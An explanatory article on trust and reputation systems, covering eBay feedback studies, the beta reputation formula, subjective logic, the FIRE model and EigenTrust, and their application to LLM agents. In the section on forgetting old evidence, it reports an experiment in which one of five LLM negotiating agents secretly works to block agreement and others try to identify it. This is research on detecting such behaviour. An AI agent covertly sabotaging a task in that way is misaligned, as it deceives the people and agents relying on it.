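# Trust and reputation systems built on third-party ratings, and how far they can be relied on for autonomous agents

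## What is a trust and reputation system?

A trust and reputation system collects reports about how people, firms or programs have behaved, turns the reports into a score, and shows the score to someone deciding whether to deal with them. The star rating in an online shop is a familiar example. In a survey of the field, Jøsang, Ismail and Boyd treat such systems as a form of decision support that also gives people a reason to behave well, because they know others will rate them. The field took shape around 2000, when auction sites had begun connecting large numbers of strangers. Computer scientists soon applied the same idea to programs, such as peers in a file-sharing network or software agents that buy services for different owners.

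A *rater* reports on the behaviour of a *rated agent*, which can be a person or software. A *relying party* uses the rated agent's score to make a decision. *Direct evidence* is the relying party's own record of past dealings with the rated agent. A *recommendation* is a rater's report to a relying party that did not see the reported dealings itself.

### Trust and reputation

Much of the literature takes its definition of trust from the sociologist Diego Gambetta, who in 1988 described it as the subjective probability that another party will perform an action on which one's own welfare depends. Jøsang, in *Trust and Reputation Systems*, separates this estimate from the readiness to act on it. In his example, a sensible person refuses to climb down an old, worn rope from a third-floor window during a fire drill, but uses it in a real fire when there is no other way out. The person's estimate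 of the rope is the same in both cases, but the alternative is much worse in the fire. Trust in the full sense includes both the estimate and the readiness to rely on it. A score can supply only the estimate. Readiness also depends on what the relying party has at stake, so the same score may be good enough for buying a postcard but not a car.

The economist Oliver Williamson argued in 1993 that, outside personal relationships, the concept of trust adds nothing to the established notions of reliability, utility and risk. Jøsang replies that economic models of risk are abstract and do not explain how to build a system that gathers the relevant reports, processes them securely and delivers the result to the people who need it. This is a fair answer, but it concedes that work on trust systems contributes mostly engineering and leaves the underlying theory of choice unchanged.

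A party's reputation is what members of a community report about it, and this can differ from how much a particular person trusts it. Suppose a garage has poor reviews but has looked after one customer's car for ten years without a fault. She trusts it because her direct evidence outweighs the reports of strangers. A newcomer to the town has only the reviews and goes elsewhere. Both choices are reasonable. Jøsang makes the general point that personal experience usually carries more weight than second-hand reports, which people fall back on when they have no experience of their own. Trust also has a scope, so trusting the garage to look after her car gives the customer no reason to trust it to look after her children.

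### From ratings to decisions

Marti divides a reputation system into three components: gathering information about behaviour, scoring and ranking the parties, and rewarding or punishing them. Gómez Mármol and Martínez Pérez (2010) found much the same processes in the many models they reviewed. Two further steps are easy to overlook. Before anyone can gather information, the system has to establish who is who, and between the score and the reward somebody has to make a decision. That makes five steps, and the auction site eBay, as Resnick and Zeckhauser (2002), in *Trust Among Strangers in Internet Transactions*, describe it, went through them like this:

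1. Identify the parties. Users traded under pseudonyms. For buyers, at least, eBay checked only that the email address worked. A user who changed pseudonym kept the old record, but one who registered again from a new address could leave it behind.
2. Collect evidence. After a sale the buyer and the seller could each rate the other +1, 0 or −1 and add a line of text. From February 2000 eBay accepted ratings only from the two parties to a completed sale.
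3. Aggregate it. eBay counted the distinct users who had left a positive rating and subtracted the distinct users who had left a negative one, so ten compliments from one friend counted once.
4. Decide. The resulting number appeared beside the seller's name on the page for each item. A buyer could click through to a breakdown and the comments, and then bid or not.
5. Reward or exclude. Here most of the work fell to the buyers, who could offer more to a well-rated seller or take their money elsewhere.

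eBay's design was central: one company stored all the ratings and published one score per user. Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt (2006), in *An integrated trust and reputation model for open multi-agent systems*, doubt that this suits an open multi-agent system, meaning a population of programs that belong to different owners and can join or leave at any time. No authority controls all of them, and an agent may have no reason to believe a central scorekeeper. They also find a single number too thin. It cannot distinguish a news service that is late but accurate from one that is quick but sometimes wrong, and different relying parties will prefer different ones.

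In a distributed design, the parties compute the scores themselves. Under Regret, an earlier model that Huynh and his co-authors discuss, each agent keeps its own database of ratings and computes its own view of everyone else. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, also distribute the computation, but each peer in a file-sharing network receives one global trust value, based on its history of uploads. Distributing the computation therefore doesn't determine whether everyone sees the same score. Azzedin, in *Taxonomy of reputation assessment in peer-to-peer systems*, judges that decentralisation makes the design problem substantially harder. With no central store of ratings, a relying party may have to search for raters, and the search can take too long or find nobody.

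That difficulty is one reason to draw on several kinds of evidence. Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt (2004), in *FIRE*, proposed a model (the name joins *fides*, Latin for trust, to "reputation") with four sources:

- Interaction trust comes from the relying party's own past dealings with the rated agent.
- Role-based trust comes from rules that the relying party's owner sets in advance, such as "a government seller usually delivers the agreed quality".
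- Witness reputation comes from the reports of other agents that have dealt with the rated agent, which the relying party has to seek out.
- Certified reputation comes from references that the rated agent has collected from past partners and presents itself.

FIRE combines the four sources into one value with a weighted mean. The last source, references, is for the hardest case, in which an agent has just arrived, has dealt with nobody, can find no witnesses and has no rule that applies. It must then rely on the references other agents show it, which are likely to be too positive because a rational agent will show only its best ones.

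### What a score is for

When two parties expect to meet again, each has a reason to behave well today. The political scientist Robert Axelrod called this the shadow of the future. Strangers who trade only once don't have that reason. *Reputation Systems* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2000) explains reputation systems as a way to restore it, because even if a buyer never returns, later buyers will look at what that buyer wrote.

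A trust and reputation system needs three conditions to work. The parties must stay around long enough to expect future dealings. Someone must record feedback about present dealings and make it visible later. People must use that feedback when they decide whom to trust.

None of the three is easy to achieve. A seller who can start again under a new name can leave old ratings behind. Buyers gain little by leaving feedback once the goods have arrived, and those with a complaint may fear a hostile rating in return. Even honest feedback may not transfer between sites. Amazon at first let users import their eBay ratings, but this ended after eBay protested that the ratings were proprietary.

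When the conditions hold, a score serves two purposes, the first of which is to reveal quality. If buyers cannot tell good sellers from bad ones, they will offer a price that reflects average quality. That price is too low for the good sellers, and some of them leave. Average quality then falls, buyers offer less, and more good sellers leave, until only the worst remain. This is George Akerlof's "market for lemons", and economists call the underlying problem adverse selection. A visible record lets good sellers charge more and stay in the market.

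The other job is to deter cheating by sellers who are able to perform well, a problem known as moral hazard. A seller who sends shoddy goods can profit today but loses the better prices and extra sales that a good record would have brought later. Deterrence works only while that future loss is larger than the immediate profit.

A reputation system can inform buyers and deter cheating, but it may do only one of these. Resnick and Zeckhauser point out that a system could deter cheating without being informative, so long as sellers believed that bad conduct would earn bad ratings and that buyers would react to them. If a seller's quality is fixed, incentives won't improve it, but its record can still warn buyers. This applies to a program whose code never changes. Its score can steer business away from it, but only its owner can respond to the loss.

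### The evidence from eBay

Resnick and Zeckhauser obtained eBay's records for February to June 1999. Among the sales of 1,000 sellers, 89% of seller-buyer pairs traded just once in that period, and most repeat purchases were made within a few days of each other. Buyers therefore had almost no direct evidence about the sellers they were paying in advance.

In a sample of 36,233 items sold, buyers rated the seller in 51.7% of the sales by the counts in the paper's table, though the text at one point gives 52.1%. Either figure is surprisingly high, given that buyers aren't paid to leave ratings. Of the ratings, 99.1% were positive, 0.3% neutral and 0.6% negative (111 out of more than 18,000).

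Nearly half of buyers left no rating, and some of them may have had complaints, so we can't safely conclude that 99% of buyers were happy. Sellers gave a negative rating 19.4% of the time when the buyer had rated them negative or neutral, compared with 1.2% overall. This pattern fits retaliation, but it also fits lost parcels that leave both sides angry, and Resnick and Zeckhauser do not claim to separate the two explanations.

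Even so, the ratings carried information. The researchers fitted a model of the probability *p* that a sale would end in a neutral or negative rating, given the seller's earlier record:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = −3.9404 + 0.7712 · ln(problems + 1) − 0.5137 · ln(positives + 1)

"Problems" here means earlier neutral and negative ratings combined. The formula gives a newcomer with no record a risk of 1.91%. A seller with 100 positive ratings and no negative ones has a risk of 0.18%, and one with 100 positives and three negatives has a risk of 0.53%, about three times as high. eBay had the ratings needed to tell these two sellers apart, but the subtraction in step three would have given them scores of 100 and 97, almost hiding the difference. A buyer who used the model to avoid the riskier half of the items would have avoided more than four-fifths of the sales that buyers reported as problems, though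 this figure comes from the same sales the researchers used to fit the model.

It is harder to tell whether a good record earns a seller more money, because experienced sellers also tend to write better descriptions and answer emails faster. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006) addressed this with an experiment in *The value of reputation on eBay*. One co-author, John Swanson, was an established dealer in vintage postcards with a score above 2,000 and a single negative rating. He made up matched pairs of lots and randomly assigned one of each pair to be sold under his usual name and the other under one of seven new identities he also ran. Packaging, shipping and correspondence were the same for all the identities.

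Over 198 usable pairs, the established identity sold 63% of its lots and the new ones sold 56%. Taking unsold lots into account, the researchers estimated that buyers would pay the established seller 8.1% more. (The 2003 working paper, *The Value of Reputation on eBay*, gave 7.6%, and both figures are cited.) The result is often cited, but the evidence for it is borderline. It passes a one-sided significance test at *p* = 0.044, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −1% to +19%, which includes zero.

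It is also unclear whether bidders paid the premium because of Swanson's public score. Bidders who had rated him before the experiment accounted for 24% of the bidder-lot combinations under his usual name and 11% under the new ones. Some of them were relying on their own dealings with him instead of his score. The researchers accept that this private knowledge could explain some or all of the premium.

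A smaller experiment tested the effect of negative ratings. The team bought lots from three of the new identities and left each one or two negative comments saying that the goods were not as described or in worse condition than advertised. They then ran 35 more matched pairs against new identities with clean records. The clean sellers sold 16 lots and the sellers with negative comments sold 14, with no measurable difference in what buyers would pay. With so few pairs, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. But the researchers guess that most buyers looked only at the net score, which one or two negatives barely change. They cite a finding by Luís Cabral and Ali Hortaçsu that the share of negative ratings began to affect prices only after eBay started to display it in 2003. If that is right, buyers could already look up negative ratings before then, but didn't act on them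 until eBay displayed them prominently.

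## How is past experience turned into a score?

eBay's method, subtracting negatives from positives, is one of the two simplest ways to turn a record into a score. The other is the plain average, which Amazon and the product-review site Epinions adopted. Jøsang finds the same strength and weakness in both: they are easy to understand, and they can give a false impression of the party they describe.

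### Two faults of the average

An average doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. A courier that delivered one parcel out of two on time and one that delivered 100 out of 200 both average 50%. Wang, Hang and Singh (2014), in *A Probabilistic Approach for Maintaining Trust Based on Evidence*, use the same pair of records to argue that trust needs a second number to represent certainty. The omission matters most at the top of a ranking, where a newcomer with a single good delivery averages 100% and ranks above a courier with 990 successes in 1,000.

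A single extreme value can also shift an average by any amount. Suppose a relying party logs a data service's response times as 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5 seconds, an average of 3.4. If a fault turns the last reading into 5,000, the average rises to about 1,002 seconds. The median, the middle value when the readings are sorted, stays at 3.

Statisticians compare how well methods resist corrupted inputs by their *breakdown point*, an idea that Davies and Gather trace to Frank Hampel's 1968 doctoral thesis. *Robustness, breakdown points, and 1-dimensional location M-estimators* (2003) defines it as the largest share of the inputs that someone can corrupt while the result still stays within some fixed bound. For the mean it is 0, because corrupting one reading is enough to move the result as far as they like. For the median of an odd number *n* of readings it is (*n* − 1)/(2*n*), which is two of the five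 readings above and approaches one half as *n* grows.

No method can tolerate corruption of half its inputs if adding a constant to every input adds the same constant to the result. For example, if half the readings are near 3 seconds and half are near 5,000, the service could be fast, with the high readings corrupted, or very slow, with the low readings corrupted. No calculation on those readings can distinguish the two cases.

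Star ratings have a fixed range, so false ratings can only move the score so far. The breakdown point, which is the share of false ratings needed to move a result without limit, therefore no longer separates the mean from the median. False ratings still do harm. If three out of ten five-star ratings are changed to one star, the mean falls to 3.8 and the median stays at 5. If six are changed, the mean falls to 2.6 and the median to 1. The median therefore resists a dishonest minority but gives no protection against a majority. It is also too coarse for outcomes that are simply good or bad, because a seller with 51 good sales in 100 gets the same median as a seller with 99.

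### The beta score

The best-known repair for the first fault comes from Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*. It leaves the second fault alone. The model supposes that the rated agent produces a good outcome with some unknown probability *p*, the same every time. Before there is any evidence, the relying party treats all values of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Then it observes *r* good outcomes and *s* bad ones. For any given *p*, the chance of such a record is proportional to *p*^*r* · (1 − *p*)^*s*, so values of *p* that fit the record well become more credible and the others less. Dividing by the total area under the curve gives the new density:

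f(*p*) = *p*^*r* · (1 − *p*)^*s* / ∫₀¹ *x*^*r* · (1 − *x*)^*s* d*x*

This is a beta distribution with parameters *r* + 1 and *s* + 1, and the score is its mean. For whole numbers the integral in the denominator equals *r*! *s*! / (*r* + *s* + 1)!. The mean needs the same integral with one more factor of *x* on top, and nearly everything cancels:

score = [(*r* + 1)! *s*! / (*r* + *s* + 2)!] ÷ [*r*! *s*! / (*r* + *s* + 1)!] = (*r* + 1) / (*r* + *s* + 2)

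The score is the plain average of the record after adding one imaginary good outcome and one imaginary bad one. An agent with no record scores 0.5, and one good outcome raises it only to 0.667. In Jøsang and Ismail's example, seven good outcomes and one bad give 0.8. They call this the most likely value of *p*, a small slip, since the curve peaks at 7/8. 0.8 is the mean of the curve and also the probability that the next outcome will be good.

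A record of 8 good and 2 bad outcomes and a record of 80 good and 20 bad both average 80%. Their beta scores are 9/12 = 0.75 and 81/102 = 0.79, because the two imaginary outcomes matter less in the longer record. The scores are close, but the longer record gives a much more certain estimate of *p*. There is a 95% chance that *p* lies between 0.48 and 0.94 for the shorter record, and between 0.71 and 0.87 for the longer one. If a relying party loses money on any agent whose *p* is below 0.6, the chance that the agent falls below that level is 12% with the shorter record and less than 1 in 10,000 with the longer one.

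The formula also separates the two eBay sellers whom subtraction made look alike. The seller with 100 positive ratings scores 0.990, and the one with 100 positives and three negatives scores 0.962, so the estimated risk of a bad sale is nearly four times as high for the second. However, its risk estimates are far off. The beta formula puts a newcomer's risk at 50%, while Resnick and Zeckhauser's fitted model put it at 1.91%. The error comes from the starting assumption that all values of *p* are equally likely, which makes little sense on a site where 99% of ratings are positive.

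Jøsang handles this with a *base rate* *a*, the score an agent gets before there is any evidence about it. The formula becomes (*r* + 2*a*) / (*r* + *s* + 2), which is the same as the original when *a* = 0.5. He suggests using the whole community's average as the base rate, perhaps raised or lowered to make it easier or harder for newcomers to enter the market. The 2 is also adjustable, and a larger number means it takes more evidence to move the score.

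The totals *r* and *s* don't have to be whole numbers. Jøsang and Ismail point out that satisfaction after a sale is rarely all or nothing, so a half-satisfactory deal can add 0.5 to each total. They also let expensive deals add more than cheap ones, so that sales of negligible value cannot dominate the score. For ratings with more than two levels, such as five stars, the same method works with a Dirichlet distribution, which generalises the beta distribution to several outcomes, and gives a separate probability for each level. These probabilities distinguish ten middling ratings from five terrible and five excellent ones, which have the same average.

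### The same record as an opinion

A score of 0.5 can mean that an agent has no record or that it has failed half the time. Some systems do not distinguish between the two. *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty* (2014) criticises an averaging method that treats a lack of evidence between two users as neutral trust, giving it the same value as equal amounts of good and bad evidence.

*Subjective logic*, which Jøsang developed, keeps the two apart by splitting the record into three parts that add up to 1. Together they form an *opinion*:

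- belief = *r* / (*r* + *s* + 2)
- disbelief = *s* / (*r* + *s* + 2)
- uncertainty = 2 / (*r* + *s* + 2)

| Good / bad outcomes | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 8 / 2 | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.75 |
| 80 / 20 | 0.784 | 0.196 | 0.020 | 0.79 |
| 50 / 50 | 0.490 | 0.490 | 0.020 | 0.5 |

The score is belief plus the base rate times the uncertainty. For 8 positive and 2 negative ratings, that is 0.667 + 0.5 × 0.167 = 0.75, the same as the beta score. An opinion holds no information beyond the two counts, and anyone can recover them from it (the positive count *r* is twice the belief divided by the uncertainty). It is useful because it shows the relying party the amount of evidence alongside the score. The relying party can then, for example, refuse to deal with anyone whose uncertainty is above 0.2.

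Uncertainty in this sense depends only on the number of outcomes. Ten good outcomes and a mixed record of five good and five bad both get 0.167. Wang and colleagues think that conflicting evidence should also lower confidence, and they measure certainty by how far the density f has moved away from the flat line it started as:

certainty = ½ ∫₀¹ |f(*x*) − 1| d*x*

By this formula, the ten good outcomes have a certainty of about 0.72 and the mixed record about 0.45. It makes sense for the mixed record to have lower certainty, since it leaves a wider range of plausible values for *p*. But the subjective-logic figure is easier to compute, and it measures how much anyone has seen of the agent.

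### Forgetting old evidence

All these formulas give an outcome from three years ago the same weight as one from yesterday. If the agent has changed since then, the old outcomes mislead. Jøsang and Ismail therefore multiply the accumulated totals by a *forgetting factor* λ between 0 and 1 at each step, before adding the new evidence:

new *r* = λ · old *r* + latest good outcomes
new *s* = λ · old *s* + latest bad outcomes

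With λ = 0.9, a good outcome counts as 1 when it arrives, 0.9 one step later and 0.81 after that. An agent that produces one good outcome per step and never fails builds up *r* = 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which approaches 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Its score levels off at 11/12 (about 0.917) and its uncertainty at 2/12, however long the good run lasts.

Jøsang illustrates the effect with 25 good outcomes followed by 25 bad ones. The last column below shows how many bad outcomes it takes to bring the score down to 0.5 or lower after the good run.

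| Forgetting factor | Most evidence that can build up | Highest possible score | Bad outcomes to reach 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no forgetting) | no limit | approaches 1 | 25 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.917 | 7 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.857 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 0 (last outcome only) | 1 | 0.667 | 1 |

Forgetting past outcomes faster makes the score reflect a change in behaviour sooner, but the score then rests on so little evidence that one unlucky outcome can ruin a good agent's score. It also clears a cheat's record sooner. Wang and colleagues criticize programmers for usually setting the forgetting factor by hand, and propose a method that adjusts it automatically to how much the agent's behaviour has varied.

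Recent systems for agents built on large language models (LLMs) use the same method. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) applies it to agents that jointly maintain a knowledge base, with decay so that an old reputation does not confer permanent authority. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) tested it on five LLM agents that negotiated 20 deals in a row while one of them secretly tried to prevent agreement. After each negotiation, the agents counted the good and bad conduct they had seen in each of the others, and ordinary code turned the counts into beta scores with a decay factor of 0.9. Each negotiation added at most one unit of evidence, so an eventful one could not outweigh all the rest. The code applied the decay even after a negotiation with no evidence, so a good agent's score drifts back towards 0.5 if nobody observes anything about it.

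The researchers then recomputed the scores from the logged evidence with other forgetting factors. The scores identified the saboteur 86.5% of the time with a factor of 0.5, 89.8% with 0.7, 91.0% with 0.9 and 89.8% with no forgetting. These differences are small. The saboteur also kept the same role in all 20 games, so there was no change in behaviour to detect, and the test offers little guidance on choosing a factor for agents that do change.

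The same experiment compared the beta score with two methods in which the LLM worked out the trust value itself, one using a fixed rubric and the other using its own criteria. Both models tested were in non-reasoning mode. With GPT-5.4-Mini, the beta score identified the saboteur 88–91% of the time, compared with 48–67% for the other methods. With Grok-4.1-Fast, the beta score did worse than the others, at 74–82% compared with 90–97%. Calculating the score with a formula evidently helps some models more than others, and it cannot correct errors in the counts the formula uses.

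### What the model assumes

The beta score assumes that every recorded outcome is correct. An eBay buyer could see whether a parcel had arrived, but with LLM agents the observer is often another model. In *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (2026), a local auditor, which can itself be an LLM, marks each contribution from a peer as 1 or 0, and the beta formula turns those marks into a score. If an agent succeeds 95% of the time and its auditor misjudges 10% of successes and 10% of failures, the recorded success rate will be 86%. More evidence does not correct this error, because the score converges on 0.86 while the uncertainty shrinks towards zero, making the relying party more confident in the wrong number.

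The outcomes must also be of one kind, so that a single *p* can describe them all. That is doubtful for LLM agents, whose reliability depends heavily on the task (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *MiniRep*).

Finally, the agent's behaviour must be stable. ElSalamouny et al. (2009) call the beta model static because it gives each party one fixed probability of success. Wang and colleagues explain that such an assumption means the agent does not respond to rewards or sanctions and treats all its partners alike. This is hard to reconcile with using scores to deter cheating. A seller who is honest only while a good record is profitable has no fixed *p*, and its past sales are poor evidence of how it will behave when cheating would earn it more. Forgetting copes with an agent that gets gradually worse, but only after bad outcomes have already harmed some relying party.

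## How are other parties' recommendations combined?

A beta score requires a record of past dealings, but a relying party, like most buyers on eBay, usually has none for the agent it is about to deal with. Even parties that deal often build up direct evidence slowly. Huynh and colleagues simulated a market with 100 providers, in which agents relying only on their own experience needed more than 100 dealings to choose reasonably well. Other agents have already dealt with some of these providers, so it makes sense to ask them, but the relying party then has to judge the rater as well as the rated agent.

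### Trusting a service and trusting a recommendation

Suppose Alice needs a car mechanic and asks Bob, who recommends Eric. Jøsang distinguishes two kinds of trust in this example. Bob trusts Eric to repair cars, which is *functional trust*, or trust in a service. Alice trusts Bob to know a good mechanic and to give his honest opinion, which is *referral trust*, or trust in a rater. Neither implies the other, since a skilled mechanic may recommend an incompetent relative, and someone who can't repair a car may still know who can.

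In a chain of recommendations, the last link must be trust in a service, and every earlier link must be trust in a rater. All the links must also have the same scope. Jøsang accepts that practical systems may have to ignore these distinctions, because they rarely have enough data to score each agent both as a service provider and as a rater.

### Discounting a recommendation

Subjective logic, the calculus of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, has a rule for discounting. Let A's opinion of B as a rater be (*b*₁, *d*₁, *u*₁), and let B report an opinion of C's service, (*b*₂, *d*₂, *u*₂). A then derives its own opinion of C:

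- belief = *b*₁ · *b*₂
- disbelief = *b*₁ · *d*₂
- uncertainty = *d*₁ + *u*₁ + *b*₁ · *u*₂

Suppose A's opinion of B is (0.5, 0.1, 0.4), and B has seen C succeed eight times and fail twice, which gives (0.667, 0.167, 0.167). A's derived belief about C is 0.5 × 0.667 = 0.333, its disbelief is 0.5 × 0.167 = 0.083, and its uncertainty is 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.167 = 0.583. With a base rate of 0.5, A's score for C is 0.333 + 0.5 × 0.583 = 0.625, while B's own score is 0.75. A's opinion is equivalent to having seen 1.14 good outcomes and 0.29 bad ones, or about 1.4 dealings compared with B's ten.

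The rule treats distrust of a rater the same as ignorance about it, since *d*₁ and *u*₁ both add to the uncertainty. If A were certain that B lies, B's report would have no effect. One could argue instead that a known liar's bad report about C is evidence in C's favour. Jøsang considers this idea and notes that few models use it, because it soon leads to several levels of deception.

The rule also limits how much weight a report can carry. With *b*₁ = 0.5, A's uncertainty cannot fall below 0.5, so A never counts B's report as more than two outcomes, whether B reports ten dealings or ten thousand. This limit is sensible if A doubts B's honesty, because a liar can claim any number of dealings, but it discards useful evidence if A simply hasn't known B for long and B really does have a large record.

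A variant of the rule multiplies by A's score for B as a rater (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7) instead of the belief, which gives C 0.675. Choosing between the two requires an assumption about how much an unfamiliar rater's reports are worth. Cerutti et al. measured how close the standard operators and their own alternatives came to a known ground truth. One of their discounting rules came closer than the traditional one, both on the expected value and on the opinion as a whole.

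Information is lost along a chain of raters, whichever rule a system uses. The table extends the example by adding raters between A and C, with a trust of (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) at each link.

| Raters between A and C | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Score | Worth in outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (A saw the dealings itself) | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.75 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.083 | 0.583 | 0.625 | 1.4 |
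| 2 | 0.167 | 0.042 | 0.792 | 0.563 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.083 | 0.021 | 0.896 | 0.531 | 0.2 |

With three raters in between, A knows almost nothing about C, and its score for C is close to the base rate. The loss is slower when the raters are more trusted, but even if the belief at each link were 0.9, three raters would cut the belief in C from 0.667 to 0.486.

### One source heard twice

A relying party can make up for weak recommendations by collecting several. Subjective logic turns each discounted opinion into counts of good and bad outcomes, then adds the counts. If A hears from B and from another equally trusted rater with a record like B's, the totals are 2.29 good outcomes and 0.57 bad ones. Compared with B's recommendation alone, the score rises from 0.625 to 0.68 and the uncertainty falls from 0.58 to 0.41.

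Adding the counts is correct only if the raters saw different dealings. *Exploring Different Types of Trust Propagation* gives the example of a woman who asks her friends whether tomorrow will be sunny. They all say yes, so she becomes more confident, but they may all have heard the same weather forecast.

The same thing happens with records. Suppose A fully trusts two raters, and both repeat E's report that C succeeded eight times and failed twice. A adds the two reports and gets 16 successes and four failures. The score rises only from 0.75 to 0.77, but the uncertainty drops from 0.17 to 0.09, although nobody has seen anything new. A can even count its own opinion as confirmation, if it tells B what it thinks of C and B later repeats it.

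To avoid counting the same evidence twice, Jøsang proposes that raters report only what they have seen for themselves. A rater without direct evidence should pass on E's report unaltered instead of blending it into its own opinion. A can then see that both reports come from E and count them once.

If A knows the whole network of who trusts whom, it can also correct for overlapping routes by calculation. One method drops the most uncertain routes until none of the rest overlap. Another keeps every route and divides the evidence on a shared link among the routes that use it. *Optimal trust network analysis with subjective logic* compared the two methods in simulation and found that they gave equal results. Neither method helps when a rater conceals where it got its opinion.

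### Finding raters

Bin Yu and Munindar Singh proposed finding raters through referrals when there is no central store of ratings. As Huynh and colleagues describe it, each agent keeps a list of acquaintances and a profile of what each one knows about. It sends a question to the acquaintances most likely to help, and each of them either answers or returns a referral, suggesting another agent to ask.

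FIRE, the four-source model, uses a version of this to find witnesses:

1. The relying party asks the two acquaintances most likely to know the rated agent.
2. An acquaintance that has dealt with the agent sends back its ratings.
3. One that has not names two acquaintances of its own, and the relying party asks those.
4. The search ends when the relying party has enough witnesses or the chain of referrals is five links long.

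With these settings, which users can change, a search contacts at most 62 agents (2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32). It may find no witnesses even when some exist. It also depends on agents' willingness to answer strangers' questions. Huynh and colleagues leave the system's operator to arrange this, for example by paying for answers.

The 2006 FIRE model weights witnesses' ratings only by age, halving the weight every five rounds. It does not discount them by how trustworthy each witness is, because it assumes that every agent reports honestly. Its designers left the separate problem of learning which raters are honest for later work.

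### References that the rated agent presents

With FIRE's certified references, the rated agent collects its own ratings by asking its partner for a signed one after a transaction. It shows the most favorable ratings to anyone considering doing business with it. The relying party gets them immediately, without having to search, and each partner has to write only one reference per transaction. Digital signatures prevent the agent from altering a reference or forging one in someone else's name.

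A signature can't reveal the references the agent left out. An agent that does good work half the time will have about ten good references after 20 dealings. If it shows only those, the beta formula gives it 11/12, or about 0.92, the same score as an agent that does good work 95% of the time and shows ten good references. A relying party that knew the total number of dealings could treat missing references as bad ones, but FIRE does not supply that number. The references themselves may also be too favorable, since the rated agent will read each one and can retaliate against a critic.

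FIRE allows for this bias by giving references a low weight when it combines its sources. The default weights are 2 for direct evidence, 2 for the owner's rules, 1 for witnesses and 0.5 for references. FIRE multiplies each weight by a reliability between 0 and 1, which rises with the number of recent ratings and falls as they differ more. One fresh rating gives a reliability of 0.5, and three identical fresh ratings give 0.875.

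Suppose a relying party has had one recent dealing with an agent and rated it −0.5 on a scale from −1 to +1. The agent then presents three recent references of +0.8 each. The direct rating gets a weight of 2 × 0.5 = 1, and the references together get 0.5 × 0.875 = 0.4375. The combined value is (1 × −0.5 + 0.4375 × 0.8) / 1.4375 = −0.10, which is negative because the relying party's one bad experience outweighs the three good references.

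However, the low weight has no effect when the relying party has only references, which is the case they were meant for. The weighted mean of a single value is that value, whatever its weight, so FIRE returns the inflated value unchanged. It does attach a very low overall reliability, at most 0.09, but a relying party that ignores this reliability will be too optimistic.

### How FIRE performed in simulation

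Huynh and colleagues tested FIRE in a market of 100 providers, of which 10 were good, 40 ordinary, 45 bad and 5 erratic. Each group of 500 consumers used a different method of choosing among nearby providers. A dealing was worth between −10 and +10 to the consumer, and a provider's quality fell for consumers outside its normal range. They compared FIRE mainly with SPORAS, a model that collects all ratings centrally, and in a separate run with a version of FIRE that had no references. The table gives the average value of a dealing.

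| Method | 1st dealing | 5th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPORAS | 0.20 | 3.53 | 3.62 |
| FIRE | −0.16 | 5.06 | 5.53 |
| Separate run: direct evidence and witnesses | −0.50 | 0.40 | 2.57 |
| Separate run: the same plus references | 0.71 | 5.02 | 5.89 |

Consumers that picked providers at random did worst throughout. According to the paper's text, FIRE led SPORAS from the first dealing, but the paper's figures put SPORAS slightly ahead there. FIRE led from the second dealing on, and its advantage settled at about two units. It also used far fewer ratings, averaging 3.28 per decision after ten rounds, compared with 15.55 for SPORAS. When agents could come and go, move around and change in quality in the same test, FIRE still earned between 4 and 5 per dealing, while SPORAS did no better than random choice.

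FIRE's lead comes partly from how the market works. Quality depends on distance, so a provider that serves one consumer well may serve another badly. FIRE gives extra weight to a consumer's own experience, while SPORAS mixes everyone's ratings together. If all consumers received the same service, SPORAS's larger pool of ratings would be more useful.

References contributed most of the early gain despite their bias, probably because most providers in this market were consistent. For a bad provider with an average of −5 and a standard deviation of 2, the best of ten dealings is worth about −1.9 on average, so even its best reference shows that it is bad. Selecting the best ratings would mislead much more with erratic providers, whose quality varied at random between −5 and 5. The best of ten dealings with one of those is worth about 4 on average, though its typical dealing is worth 0. However,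 only 5 of the 100 providers were erratic. Since every rater in the simulation was honest, the results show how useful witnesses and references are at best.

### EigenTrust

EigenTrust, the file-sharing scheme of Kamvar and colleagues, computes global scores by following recommendations through the entire network. It uses the same score to judge a peer's service and its recommendations, on the assumption that peers who provide authentic files are also likely to be honest about others.

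The calculation begins with local trust. Peer *i* takes the number of satisfactory downloads it has had from peer *j*, subtracts the unsatisfactory ones, and sets any negative result to zero. It then divides by the total over all peers:

*c*ᵢⱼ = max(*s*ᵢⱼ, 0) / Σⱼ max(*s*ᵢⱼ, 0)

Each peer's trust in others now adds up to 1. Without this step, a malicious peer could give its friends a rating of a million. But the step loses information, because a peer that has cheated *i* gets the same zero as one that *i* has never met. The subtraction has the same weakness as eBay's. The values are also purely relative, so they rank peers but don't measure whether any of them is good.

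Next, peer *i* asks the peers it trusts for their local trust values and weights each answer by its trust in the peer that gave it. It can then ask their friends, and the friends of those friends. Kamvar and colleagues show that, under conditions the final step guarantees, everyone who continues long enough arrives at the same list of values, whoever they started with. In practice the system starts with some initial distribution of trust *t* and repeats one update until the values settle:

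new *t*ⱼ = Σᵢ *c*ᵢⱼ · *t*ᵢ

A peer's score is the share of time a walker would spend there if they moved from each peer to another with a probability equal to the local trust between them. Google's PageRank scores web pages in much the same way.

The walker can get trapped among colluding peers. For example, a network might have two honest peers, A and B, and two colluders, C and D. A gives 0.9 of its trust to B and 0.1 to C, which once sent it a good file. B trusts only A, and C and D trust only each other. If each peer starts with a quarter of the trust, A and B lose 10% of their combined trust to the colluders every two updates, and none of it comes back. The colluders have 83% of the trust after 20 updates and 99.7% after 100, and their share approaches 100%.

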